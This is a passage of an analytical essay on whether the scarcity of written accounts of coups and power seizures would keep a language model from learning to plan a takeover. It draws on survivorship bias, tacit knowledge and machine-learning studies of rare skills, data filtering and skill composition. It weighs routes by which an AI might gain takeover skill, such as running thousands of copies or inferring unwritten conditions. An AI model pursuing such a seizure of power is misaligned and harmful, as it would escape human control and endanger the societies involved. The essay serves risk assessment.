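100 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 talented

900 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 28 ordinary.

A talented plotter is more than five times as likely as an ordinary one to win all five struggles, but most of the 45 plotters who win all five are ordinary. Someone who studied only those winners would mostly be learning from ordinary plotters.

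Unlike coin tosses, real struggles affect one another, because a leader who wins one usually enters the next with more troops and money. This makes the winners look even more impressive without making them more skilled. Napoleon also needed luck, including Joubert's death and a brother who presided over the Council of Five Hundred. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast, replying to an essay on intelligence and power, makes the same point about the Soviet Union, arguing that history happened only once and that other driven people could have ended up in Stalin's place.

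This selection objection weakens the reply from human history, but it doesn't show that the scarcity argument is right. If position and luck matter more than skill, an AI in a good position might take power without much skill, so a lack of examples would delay it less. An AI might also be able to try many times. A plan with a 1% chance of success, attempted 100 times independently, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts against the same society are unlikely to be independent, though, because each failure that people notice gives them a chance to prepare for the next attempt.

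### What survivors teach

Learning mainly from winners gives a distorted picture, a problem known as survivorship bias. Management scholars have studied it closely because business books have the same fault as victors' memoirs. Jerker Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, notes that the companies anyone can observe are those that survived while many others were eliminated. Books and the business press then concentrate on the most successful survivors. Denrell shows that this undersampling of failure can create false beliefs about what works, especially about risk.

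An example with invented numbers illustrates his point. Suppose 200 cautious commanders each gain 1 point over their careers. Of 200 bold commanders, half gain 4 points, and the other half lose 5 and disappear from view. The bold commanders average −0.5 points, which is worse than the cautious ones. But among the commanders who are still around to write memoirs, the bold average 4 and the cautious average 1, so a reader would conclude that bold commanders gain four times as much.

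This error can arise even if the bold survivors' memoirs are accurate in every detail, and reading more of them only strengthens the mistaken conclusion. Correcting it requires finding out what happened to the other 100 bold commanders.

A 2004 Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Denrell's research describes how the bias affects what we learn from people as well as from companies. Organisations promote managers who do well and remove those who do badly, so an ambitious junior who copies the people at the top may be copying risks that ruined others. Statistical techniques could correct for the missing failures, but people seldom use them. According to Denrell, psychological biases mislead us even when we know as much about a failure as about a success.

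Someone who learned about power from victors' accounts would therefore tend to be overconfident as well as ill-informed. This helps the scarcity argument, because examples in which daring nearly always succeeds might give a weak AI a reason to attack early, which a mere shortage of examples does not. Survivorship bias in the training text is a better reason than scarcity to expect early, clumsy attempts.

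The strength of this effect in a language model is uncertain. The bias distorts the evidence on coups less than the evidence on companies, because scholars list failed coups alongside successful ones. The training text also includes Denrell's work and many popular warnings about survivorship bias. A model trained on those warnings can explain the fallacy but may still plan as if the memoirs were a fair sample, much as people do.

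### Learning from one case or none

Armies, airlines and nuclear plants also have to learn from events that seldom happen to them. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies organisations use, which are to experience the rare event more richly and to simulate experience they never had.

Experiencing an event richly means drawing many observations from one case. A historian of Napoleon's coup can ask why the soldiers hesitated, why the deputies failed to vote in time, and why the government's other members gave way. Different people made each of these decisions for different reasons. Participants also wanted different things and remembered the day differently, so a single coup can supply dozens of smaller lessons about loyalty and timing. Language models are well suited to this kind of study because they can compare every published memoir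 of an event.

Near-misses are one source of simulated experience. Airlines have very few collisions but many near-misses, which investigators treat as information about collisions that might have happened. People can also imagine how a past event might have gone differently. If Lucien had not been presiding, the deputies might well have outlawed Napoleon, and he might then have lost his troops. Considering the other possible outcomes, several of them disastrous, gives a fairer idea of how good the plan was than looking only at its success.

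March and his colleagues also assess how far to trust these methods. They distinguish reliability, meaning that people come to share a stable interpretation of what happened, from validity, meaning that the interpretation helps them predict and control events. An organisation can easily have reliability without validity. For example, a near-miss between aircraft is ambiguous because it shows both that the danger was real and that the safeguards worked. A model trained on a large literature about one coup might learn the agreed interpretation well and still be wrong about the next coup.

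Suppose someone sorts past coups by how they were decided and wants to know the chance that the next one will be decided in a way not on the list. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that nobody can learn it to within a fixed percentage of its true value without further assumptions about how the possibilities are distributed. If the true chance is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only a millionth, but it wrongly implies that the event can't happen.

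People learn from a few cases by assuming that new cases resemble the ones they know. A plotter, for example, assumes that soldiers in his country fear punishment much as soldiers do elsewhere. A model that has read widely about human behaviour can make many such assumptions, but it cannot be sure from reading alone that they hold for something that has never happened, such as an AI trying to govern people who know it is an AI.

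### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even careful study of the written record also fails if the important facts were never written down. The best-known demonstration comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently developed. The teams were professional physicists who could read published descriptions of the device, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had dealt directly with people who already had a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

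One obstacle to building the laser was that the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and a circuit diagram doesn't show the length of wires. A physicist could copy the diagram correctly and still build a laser that didn't work. Builders with working lasers often had short wires without realising that this mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it even in an honest and thorough paper.

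Know-how of this sort is called tacit knowledge. Collins later divided it by why it stays unwritten. People could write some of it down but don't, because they want to keep it secret, think it obvious or haven't noticed it. Once someone noticed the wire, for example, anyone could read about it. Some belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. The rest belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in that community, as soldiers learn what counts as an insult in their regiment this year.

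Bodily knowledge matters little for taking power. Secrets matter more, since successful plotters have good reasons to keep them, but a capable reader can sometimes infer what an account omits. Community knowledge is the hardest for a model to get. An officer deciding whether a colleague will join a plot relies on years of shared meals and on how the colleague behaved in an earlier crisis. Books can explain that such judgments matter and how people have made them, but they don't contain the facts about this particular colleague. Messages and recordings might, if the AI had access to them.

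The teams trying to build the laser had most of what they needed from the literature and their own training. They lacked a few crucial details, which they could learn by visiting a working laboratory. If takeover skill is similar, a model that has read everything may be missing only a little, which it could pick up quickly from contact with the right people. It would be missing much more if the skill depends mostly on community knowledge, which also goes out of date.

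### Does power come from intelligence at all?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the remainder is large. In *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an article for his newsletter Understanding AI, he argues that raw intelligence cannot replace interaction with the world. Military planners work with incomplete information and discover their mistakes once the battle starts. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. Lee also draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write in *AI Snake Oil* that "most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified". They expect that beyond some point AI will improve only by learning from real dealings with people over long periods.

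Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car as their example. Prototypes improved quickly at first, then more slowly, because engineers could deal with the rare situations that cause trouble only after they turned up on real streets. Waymo needed more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service. Politics should be harder still because, unlike a street, people who suspect a plot change their behaviour to defeat it.

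Lee's argument supports the weak version of the scarcity argument, in which AI learns to take power later than it learns to deceive. A conversation shows within minutes whether a lie has worked, but an ally's loyalty may go untested for years. An AI that had to learn about loyalty from real cases would need to wait for each result, and faster computers would speed up only its work between results.

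Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions the link between intelligence and power more directly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people discovered and stored, and from banks, communications and other ways to coordinate large numbers of people. According to this argument, an AI as clever as one human, but without a society to draw on, would be as powerful as Alice.

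Grace applies the same reasoning to an AI somewhat cleverer than any human. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it. The cleverest people also don't run the world today. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person.

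The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. He writes that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and that strategy games such as Diplomacy mislead us because they isolate and reward clever scheming. Presidents are powerful because millions of people regard their governments as legitimate. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* agrees that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, but adds that charm is partly a mental ability, so politicians may be cleverer than they seem.

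These arguments treat two obstacles as one. Some of what Bob has and Alice lacks is knowledge, which an AI might get by reading. The rest is his position: people employ him, pay him, listen to him and recognise his rights. Grace points out that humans may decline to give AI systems these things, and that the income from an AI's work may go to its owners. That would limit an AI's access without limiting its skill.

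### How much can intelligence make up for?

Grace partly answers her own argument. If power depends on humanity's stored knowledge, then whoever absorbs that knowledge best has an advantage, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at this and at coordinating. She adds a reservation similar to Collins's, that people also inherit information by copying customs and using things others have made. A factory owner, for example, benefits from knowledge that neither the owner nor any reader of the internet could state. But AI systems could learn from these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

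Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, lists speed and memory among the reasons an AI might have overwhelming power even without superhuman manipulation. An AI could start out knowing all public data, whereas Lenin had to choose which books to read in the time he had. Before each decision, an AI could also check its view of an uprising against every other uprising on record, which Lenin could not do.

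Readers of Understanding AI argued at length about how far such knowledge can replace trials. One said that a simulation always simplifies, and that only a physical test shows whether the simplifications were harmless. For example, if a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a rocket part, the simulated rocket would fly and the real one would fail. Another replied that engineers design skyscrapers from the records and calculations of earlier projects, without watching prototypes collapse, and that new designs stand up the first time.

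Both are right about their own examples. Steel behaves the same way in every building, so old measurements apply to new towers. A conspiracy is more like the rocket with the faulty part, because its outcome can depend on one person who has privately changed his mind. More reading would tell an AI how often conspirators defect and what usually pushes them to do it, but not who was going to defect. It could then choose plans that would survive a defection, which is a substitute for some experience.

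AI systems could also gain experience in a way that people cannot. A rival who wanted Napoleon's ten years of practice had to take ten years to get it, but a developer can copy an AI. Several readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast argue that Patel's comparison with individual politicians therefore misses the point. A thousand copies could each work in a different organisation, and if the developer trained the next model on all their experiences, that model would begin with a thousand careers' worth of dealings with people. The first thousand careers would still take time, and a thousand organisations would have to let an AI in.

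## Can a language model be good at something it has seldom read about?

The scarcity argument assumes that a model's skill at a task depends on how many examples of it the model has read. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption with trivia questions, ciphers, chess and biology. It holds up well when a model has to recall a fact, but much less well when the model has to apply a method. None of the experiments involved taking power, so their relevance depends on how much of takeover skill is knowledge of particular facts.

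### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models answer trivia questions better when their training text covers the answer more often. The researchers used software to tag the people, places and things in the training text, then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents containing both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

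People who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant articles in front of them did best on the rarest ones, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the number of documents very likely affected how well the model answered. Deleting documents made little difference to questions that had only a few, because the first model had done badly on those too.

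Models got better at recalling rare facts as they grew, but only slowly. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about such facts well. Retrieval, in which the system looks up a relevant document and adds it to the prompt, was a more practical remedy. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on improving retrieval, still treats rare facts as a weakness of language models and adds that models tend to confuse them with more popular ones. A model might therefore describe the 1973 coup in Chile accurately but attribute details from it to an obscure revolt elsewhere, though a planner with a search engine could quickly correct that mistake.

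Models that connect images with text show a similar pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 such models, five training datasets and 4,029 concepts, from species of fish to brushing teeth. Each time the number of training examples of a concept grew tenfold, performance on it rose by roughly the same amount. The pattern held when the researchers took a set of 200 million training samples and removed the 50 million most similar to the test material.

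If *n* is the number of examples, the relationship is

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. BLOOM's scores rose in much the same way, by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

This formula supports the premise, but it also limits how much scarcity can matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that skill at lying and skill at staging coups both followed it with BLOOM's slope. Ten million examples of lying against 500 coups is a ratio of 20,000, which gives a gap of

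10 × log₁₀(20,000) ≈ 43 points.

If the amount of text matters instead, the earlier estimates of 3 billion tokens about lying and 1.3 billion about coups give a gap of less than 4 points. The same law therefore predicts a serious or a trivial handicap, depending on what counts as an example.

### Rare versions of familiar tasks

The scarcity argument is about skill, but trivia tests memory. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing skill by comparing pairs of tasks that are about equally complex but not equally common on the internet. For example, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of three appears often in books and web pages because Julius Caesar used it, while a shift of two is rare. The table gives the scores of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time.

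| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encoding in a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant | 13% |
| Calculating a simple formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Similar formula with no special use | 0% |

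Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. It mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%.

These results are good evidence for the scarcity argument. A person who can undo a shift of three can also undo a shift of two, because the method is the same. If GPT-4 couldn't make that small step, it is reasonable to doubt that a similar model could apply what it had read about party politics to seizing a state. The researchers claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models cannot do them. They had also asked for answers directly, although researchers already knew that asking a model to work step by step helps.

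OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train a model called o1 to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 the same pairs of tasks, and most of the gap disappeared. It scored 100% on acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on acronyms from second letters. But when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the letter *i*, o1 again did better on the common version. It also needed many more tokens to solve the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even when it solved both versions equally well.

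Both models are now old, but the change from one to the other is more informative than either set of scores. OpenAI trained the newer model to reason, and it got better at tasks it had seldom read about, presumably without OpenAI collecting thousands of second-letter acronyms to train it on. The remaining gap on harder problems still matters to the scarcity argument, because planning a takeover would be very hard.

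### Where does a model's reasoning come from?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked backward from a model's answers to estimate which training documents had made those answers more likely. Removing a document and retraining the model would measure its effect exactly, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. The researchers instead used an approximation called an influence function, which estimates how an answer's probability would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

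They ranked 5 million documents in this way for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

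A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others, even though the numbers were different. Many of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did it. The models had apparently learned a method from many documents, each contributing a little, instead of looking up a stored answer.

If planning works like this, a model doesn't need to have read about many coups to plan one, as long as it has read enough about how people plan. But Ruis and colleagues found this sharing of documents only within a single type of problem. Learning to calculate one slope from explanations of other slopes requires much less generalization than learning to overthrow a government from books about business strategy. Their questions also had one right answer, took only a few steps to solve, and involved no opponent trying to stop the model.

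Some later evidence suggests that methods can carry over even between unrelated subjects. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models briefly on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, yet it helped the models learn from the later material in several of these fields. This supports a general kind of transfer, but a model that learns faster still needs material to learn from.

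### Working out what no text states

Models can also learn facts that none of their training documents contain. In one experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave five large cities, including Paris, code names such as "City 50337". It then further trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between each code-named city and various known ones, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement said where any code-named city was. When later asked for the cities' real names, without being shown the distances again, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It also often answered correctly when asked what people ate there, which it could only have worked out by identifying the city first.

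In another test, models saw the results of individual coin flips and had to judge how biased each coin was. A model must combine at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were not very accurate, but those trained on the more biased coin consistently gave a higher probability to the larger bias. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

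This could weaken the argument that plotters' secrecy keeps a model from learning. Suppose successful plotters all relied on a condition that none of them mentioned, as the laser builders in Collins's study relied on a short wire. If the condition affected events in many documented cases, a model might infer it from the pattern. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this research to models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later.

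A hidden pattern is much harder to infer from history than from a list of distances. A few accurate distances are enough to locate a city, and *Connecting the Dots* supplied about 5,000 statements for each one, whereas a few hundred coups are compatible with many different explanations. The models also did poorly when the hidden pattern was more complicated, such as a mixture of two mathematical functions. *Connecting the Dots* concluded that models of that time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

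### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A model that learns chess by imitating people can become better than any of the players it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in records of human games from a public website, without telling them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500.

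The models did so by averaging out individual players' mistakes. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and 10% choose each of six different blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most common move will play the position correctly every time, although most of the players it learned from got it wrong. If it chose moves at random in proportion to their frequency, it would be right only 40% of the time. In the experiment, the improvement appeared only when the researchers set the models to strongly favour the most likely move.

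Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. If the 60% had all made the same mistake, the model would make it too, every time. The moves in the games of players rated up to 1500 were less varied, which may explain why the model trained on them gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can invent solutions beyond any human expert.

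*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies two more ways a model can do better than its sources. If experts write mainly about what they know, the model can learn to rely on whoever knows most about each subject. It can also combine facts when no single expert knows them all. The paper tests these ideas with simulated experts writing about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in their own ways, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. All three ways require sufficiently varied sources.

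A model that read about one plotter who misjudged the navy and another who misjudged the trade unions could avoid both mistakes. But survivorship bias skews victors' memoirs in the same direction, so averaging the memoirs would not remove the bias.

### Removing a subject from the training text

The closest thing to a direct test of the scarcity argument comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that someone might misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to this subject from some models' training data. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage, including a lot of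 harmless science.

The filtered models learned much less about the hazardous subject. When the researchers measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer, without showing it the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because models can often pick the right option without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtering had no noticeable effect on general knowledge or common sense.

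The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even when the researchers trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Earlier safeguards, designed to suppress knowledge a model already had, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

So far, the results fit the premise about examples. But the researchers also wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Although they had never learned the facts, they could still read and use a technical passage because they had learned to do that from other text.

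For an AI that can search the internet, missing facts about past coups would therefore be a small obstacle. But the test with summaries was easy because each summary contained the answer to its question. A history of a coup doesn't explain how to carry one out next year in a different country. No experiment of this kind has removed political history from a model's training text, returned some of it in the prompt, and measured how well the model planned.

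The experiment also tested knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological work, which would have required long tasks and tools that such small models could not handle. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers who had filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. Scarcity could limit takeover skill for a long time if that skill depends on a few precise facts. But if it is closer to a general ability to plan and persuade, a model would learn most of it from text that a filter for coups would not remove.

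The filtering also removed nearly everything on a subject, while an ordinary corpus, though short on writing about power, still contains something like a thousand books' worth of text on how plotters acted. A closer comparison would keep different amounts of the material and measure how quickly skill improved as the amount grew.

### Is predicting people harder than imitating them?

Two essays from 2023 give opposite impressions of how far a model trained on human writing could go. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it did. Suppose a web page gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict what follows, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist can observe the result of an experiment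 and report it, but a model has to guess the result from the description of the method.

Training therefore keeps rewarding a model for improving beyond human ability. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT-4 to factor large numbers, and his critics replied that a reward for some ability does not mean a model will acquire it. Whether it does depends on how the model works and learns. Training on news reports about coups, for example, rewards a model for guessing who will win. But coups account for only around 0.009% of the text by the earlier estimate, so the model gains almost nothing from guessing well.

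In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), Roger Dearnaley argues that even an enormous model, trained on everything people have written, would imitate people extremely accurately when continuing human text. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's intelligence.) It would not imitate someone with an IQ of 1,000, because no such person has written anything for it to learn from. He compares this with films about geniuses, in which writers of ordinary intelligence make predictable mistakes about how a genius would behave.

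He guesses, generously in his view, that a model might extrapolate from the cleverest human writers to an IQ of about 240. Going further would require AI agents at that level to write a new training corpus. If such agents needed 2.4 times as much computing power as an average human imitation, and the new corpus had to be 2.4 times as large as the internet, then producing it would cost

2.4 × 2.4 ≈ 5.8

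times as much as generating the original internet with AI agents of average human intelligence. Each later round would again cost more than the last. These numbers are speculative, and Dearnaley acknowledges that they depend heavily on his assumptions.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky describes what training rewards, while Dearnaley describes what a model produces when asked to continue human writing. A model could be capable of spotting the flaw in a general's plan and still write the flawed plan, because a typical general would have written it that way. Further training or a different prompt might then bring out the better plan. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay said in 2024 that the dispute was losing practical importance, since developers no longer rely on predicting human text alone.

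The limit that Dearnaley describes would delay only the more extreme takeover scenarios, because it would apply only to a planner far beyond any human. Lenin and Napoleon were within the human range, and so are the people whose plans fill the corpus. An AI that planned as well as the best of them, and ran in thousands of copies, would already be a serious competitor for power if it had the necessary access.

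### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Dearnaley later added an exception for mathematics, and perhaps programming, where a computer can check results quickly and reliably. He thought AI might become far better than any human at mathematics long before it reached the same level in fields where checking takes longer. In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that everyone who had written about them had failed to solve.

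One was the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra about when certain functions can be reversed. A counterexample that came from work with the AI model Fable shows that it is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a new method for solving a famous logic problem. The method is fast enough to refute a hypothesis that many results in computer science depended on.

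These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples.

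No training text contained a solution to any of these problems, so a model can achieve something without having read a finished example of it. The strictest version of the premise, that a model cannot be expected to do what no one has recorded doing, is therefore wrong. This result fits the research on reasoning, which found that models learn methods from many documents and apply them to new cases.

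The results are weaker evidence about subjects with little written material, because the models had trained on a vast number of mathematical proofs. Developers could also train them further on problems with answers that a computer can check. A proof can be checked in minutes, but there is no such check for a plan to take over a country. A closer parallel to the mathematics would be an AI that produced a new and successful strategy in a contest between people, where the methods are well documented but each result takes months.

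### Would a model need a quadrillion cases?

The most precise version of the scarcity argument includes an estimate of how many examples a model would need. According to this version, ChatGPT learned from about a quadrillion tokens, each of which gave it one chance to make a prediction and correct its mistake, so an AI that produced plans instead of text would need about a quadrillion historical cases. People have documented far fewer, so training such an AI would be impossible.

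The first problem is that a quadrillion tokens is more than a thousand times too high. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the largest language models of 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Even the 15 trillion tokens assumed earlier for a whole modern corpus is 1.5% of a quadrillion.

A larger mistake is to treat one case as equivalent to one token. A documented case contains a long series of events, decisions and consequences, and a model makes a prediction at every token of the account. With 20 book-lengths of text per coup, as in the earlier estimate, one case supplies

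20 × 130,000 = 2.6 million tokens.

At that rate, a quadrillion tokens would come from about 385 million cases, and 15 trillion tokens from about 5.8 million. Even if every case had only one 1,000-word newspaper report, which would supply more than 1,300 tokens, the estimate would be more than 1,000 times too high.

Supporters can fairly object that those 2.6 million tokens all describe one event with one outcome. If the outcome is what teaches a planner, the proper comparison is with other systems that learned from outcomes or from complete examples. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained started with no knowledge and drew on a database of about a billion games. That is a great deal of experience for a rating of 1500, which supports the view that learning a skill from nothing by imitation takes a lot of data, but it is still only one-millionth of a quadrillion.

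Before reading its first account of a coup, a language model would already have learned from other text what soldiers do, why people obey orders and how rumours spread. GPT-3.5 could identify a hidden city from about 5,000 distances because it already knew where the other cities were. The more a model already knows, the fewer new cases it needs. The estimate does not account for this, because it assumes that the model must learn everything from the cases themselves.

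The corrections don't produce a reliable figure either. Five million cases would still be far more than the 491 coup attempts on record, and O'Brien and colleagues found that 300 million tokens on a subject missing from a small model's training data were not enough to make up for the gap. The coup library has about four times as many tokens, and its subject has been in commercial models' training data from the start. Whether the library is enough depends on how much planning skill a model has learned from other material, which we can't measure by counting coups.

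## Is taking power one rare skill or many common ones combined?

A model can learn more about taking power from writing on other subjects if more of the work consists of ordinary activities. Critics of the scarcity argument think nearly all of it does. Someone who takes over a country has to persuade people, run an organisation, raise money, keep supplies moving, protect secrets, break into or defend computer systems and plan years ahead, and people have written about each of these at great length. In this decomposition reply, the critics accept that complete power seizures are rare in the record but deny that a model needs to read about them.

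The component skills are well documented. Business schools teach from case studies of companies that grew, merged or collapsed. Armies publish manuals on moving fuel and food, and historians explain which campaigns failed because supplies ran short. Bankruptcy courts explain how firms ran out of money, and security companies describe how intruders got into networks and how they were detected. People doing ordinary work also have less reason than plotters to hide what they did. If such writing makes up 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, which is only a guess, it comes to 150 billion tokens, more than 100 times the size of the coup library estimated earlier.

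But a good accountant, a good recruiter and a good locksmith can't necessarily rob a bank together. If a model must learn from examples how to combine the skills needed to take power, the scarcity of successful seizures in human writing would still limit its ability to combine them, even if it can learn each skill separately.

### Does a conqueror have to be good at everything?

The sceptic who described the "warning shot regime" expects AI systems to have serious flaws outside the work their developers train them for. Training removes only the flaws that hurt performance in that work, just as Bobby Fischer could believe in conspiracy theories without playing worse chess. On this view, an AI would probably be bad at conquering the planet, because nobody trains it to do that.

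One reader replied that developers may train AI for conquest without meaning to, because companies will want AI that is good at strategic planning, influencing people, controlling physical systems, computer security, research, engineering, running large organisations, and communicating with people and other AIs. The reader argued that the skills for taking control of humanity overlap far more with those for running a multinational corporation than the skills for playing chess do with those for judging conspiracy theories.

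Another reader objected that humans also train in all these areas but nobody masters every one, and that a world conqueror would have to be close to the best in each. The first reader accepted that requirement but thought a general-purpose AI could meet it, because such systems tend to improve at everything together, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3. The other reader compared that improvement to a child's between the ages of ten and twenty, when the child gets better at everything but still ends up with a speciality.

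The disagreement turns on how closely the eight abilities go together. Suppose one person in a thousand reaches the required standard in each area. If the areas were unrelated, the chance of reaching it in all eight would be

0.001⁸ = 10⁻²⁴,

and nobody alive would qualify. If they were perfectly correlated, about eight million people would. Human abilities lie somewhere in between, partly because ten years spent on engineering are ten years not spent on politics. A single training run can cover both, so there is less reason to expect a model to have to choose.

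The objector later explained that the standard included other AIs, so an AI trying to take power would have to beat specialised systems as well as people. The objector also agreed that even an unspecialised AI might overtake the best human specialists. The objection therefore supports the scarcity argument much less, because it gives a reason to think that rival AIs would stop a takeover, not that an AI would lack the skill.

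Both readers also expect too much of a single individual. Napoleon needed his brother to rescue his coup, and Lenin left most of the October operation to Trotsky. Only the group as a whole has to be good at everything. The sceptic who started the debate expects AI to work this way too, with a manager assigning work to specialised systems, just as a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner would beat the best triathlete. The sceptic finds this reassuring because people could replace a rebellious manager and lose little. That is a reason to hope people could keep control, but such a confederation would still have every skill on the list, and its manager would need the ability to combine them.

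### Combining skills learned separately

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason to think that this ability comes with scale. They treat a corpus as a huge number of short passages, each of which takes a few randomly drawn skills to understand. For example, a passage might say that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal define a model's competence at a skill as how often it correctly answers questions about passages that require that skill.

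Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. If we join the passages at random in pairs and count a pair as a failure when the model misunderstands either half, at most 20% of the pairs fail. A better model that misunderstands only 5% of single passages fails on at most 10% of pairs, which is no more than the weaker model's failure rate on single passages. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to prove that the better model then has at least the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the weaker one had for single skills.

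Making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves its avoidable prediction error, the part not caused by the unpredictability of language. So if a model is reasonably good at single skills today, one ten times larger should be as good at combining two, one a hundred times larger at combining four, and one a thousand times larger at combining eight, even if they haven't seen each combination in training.

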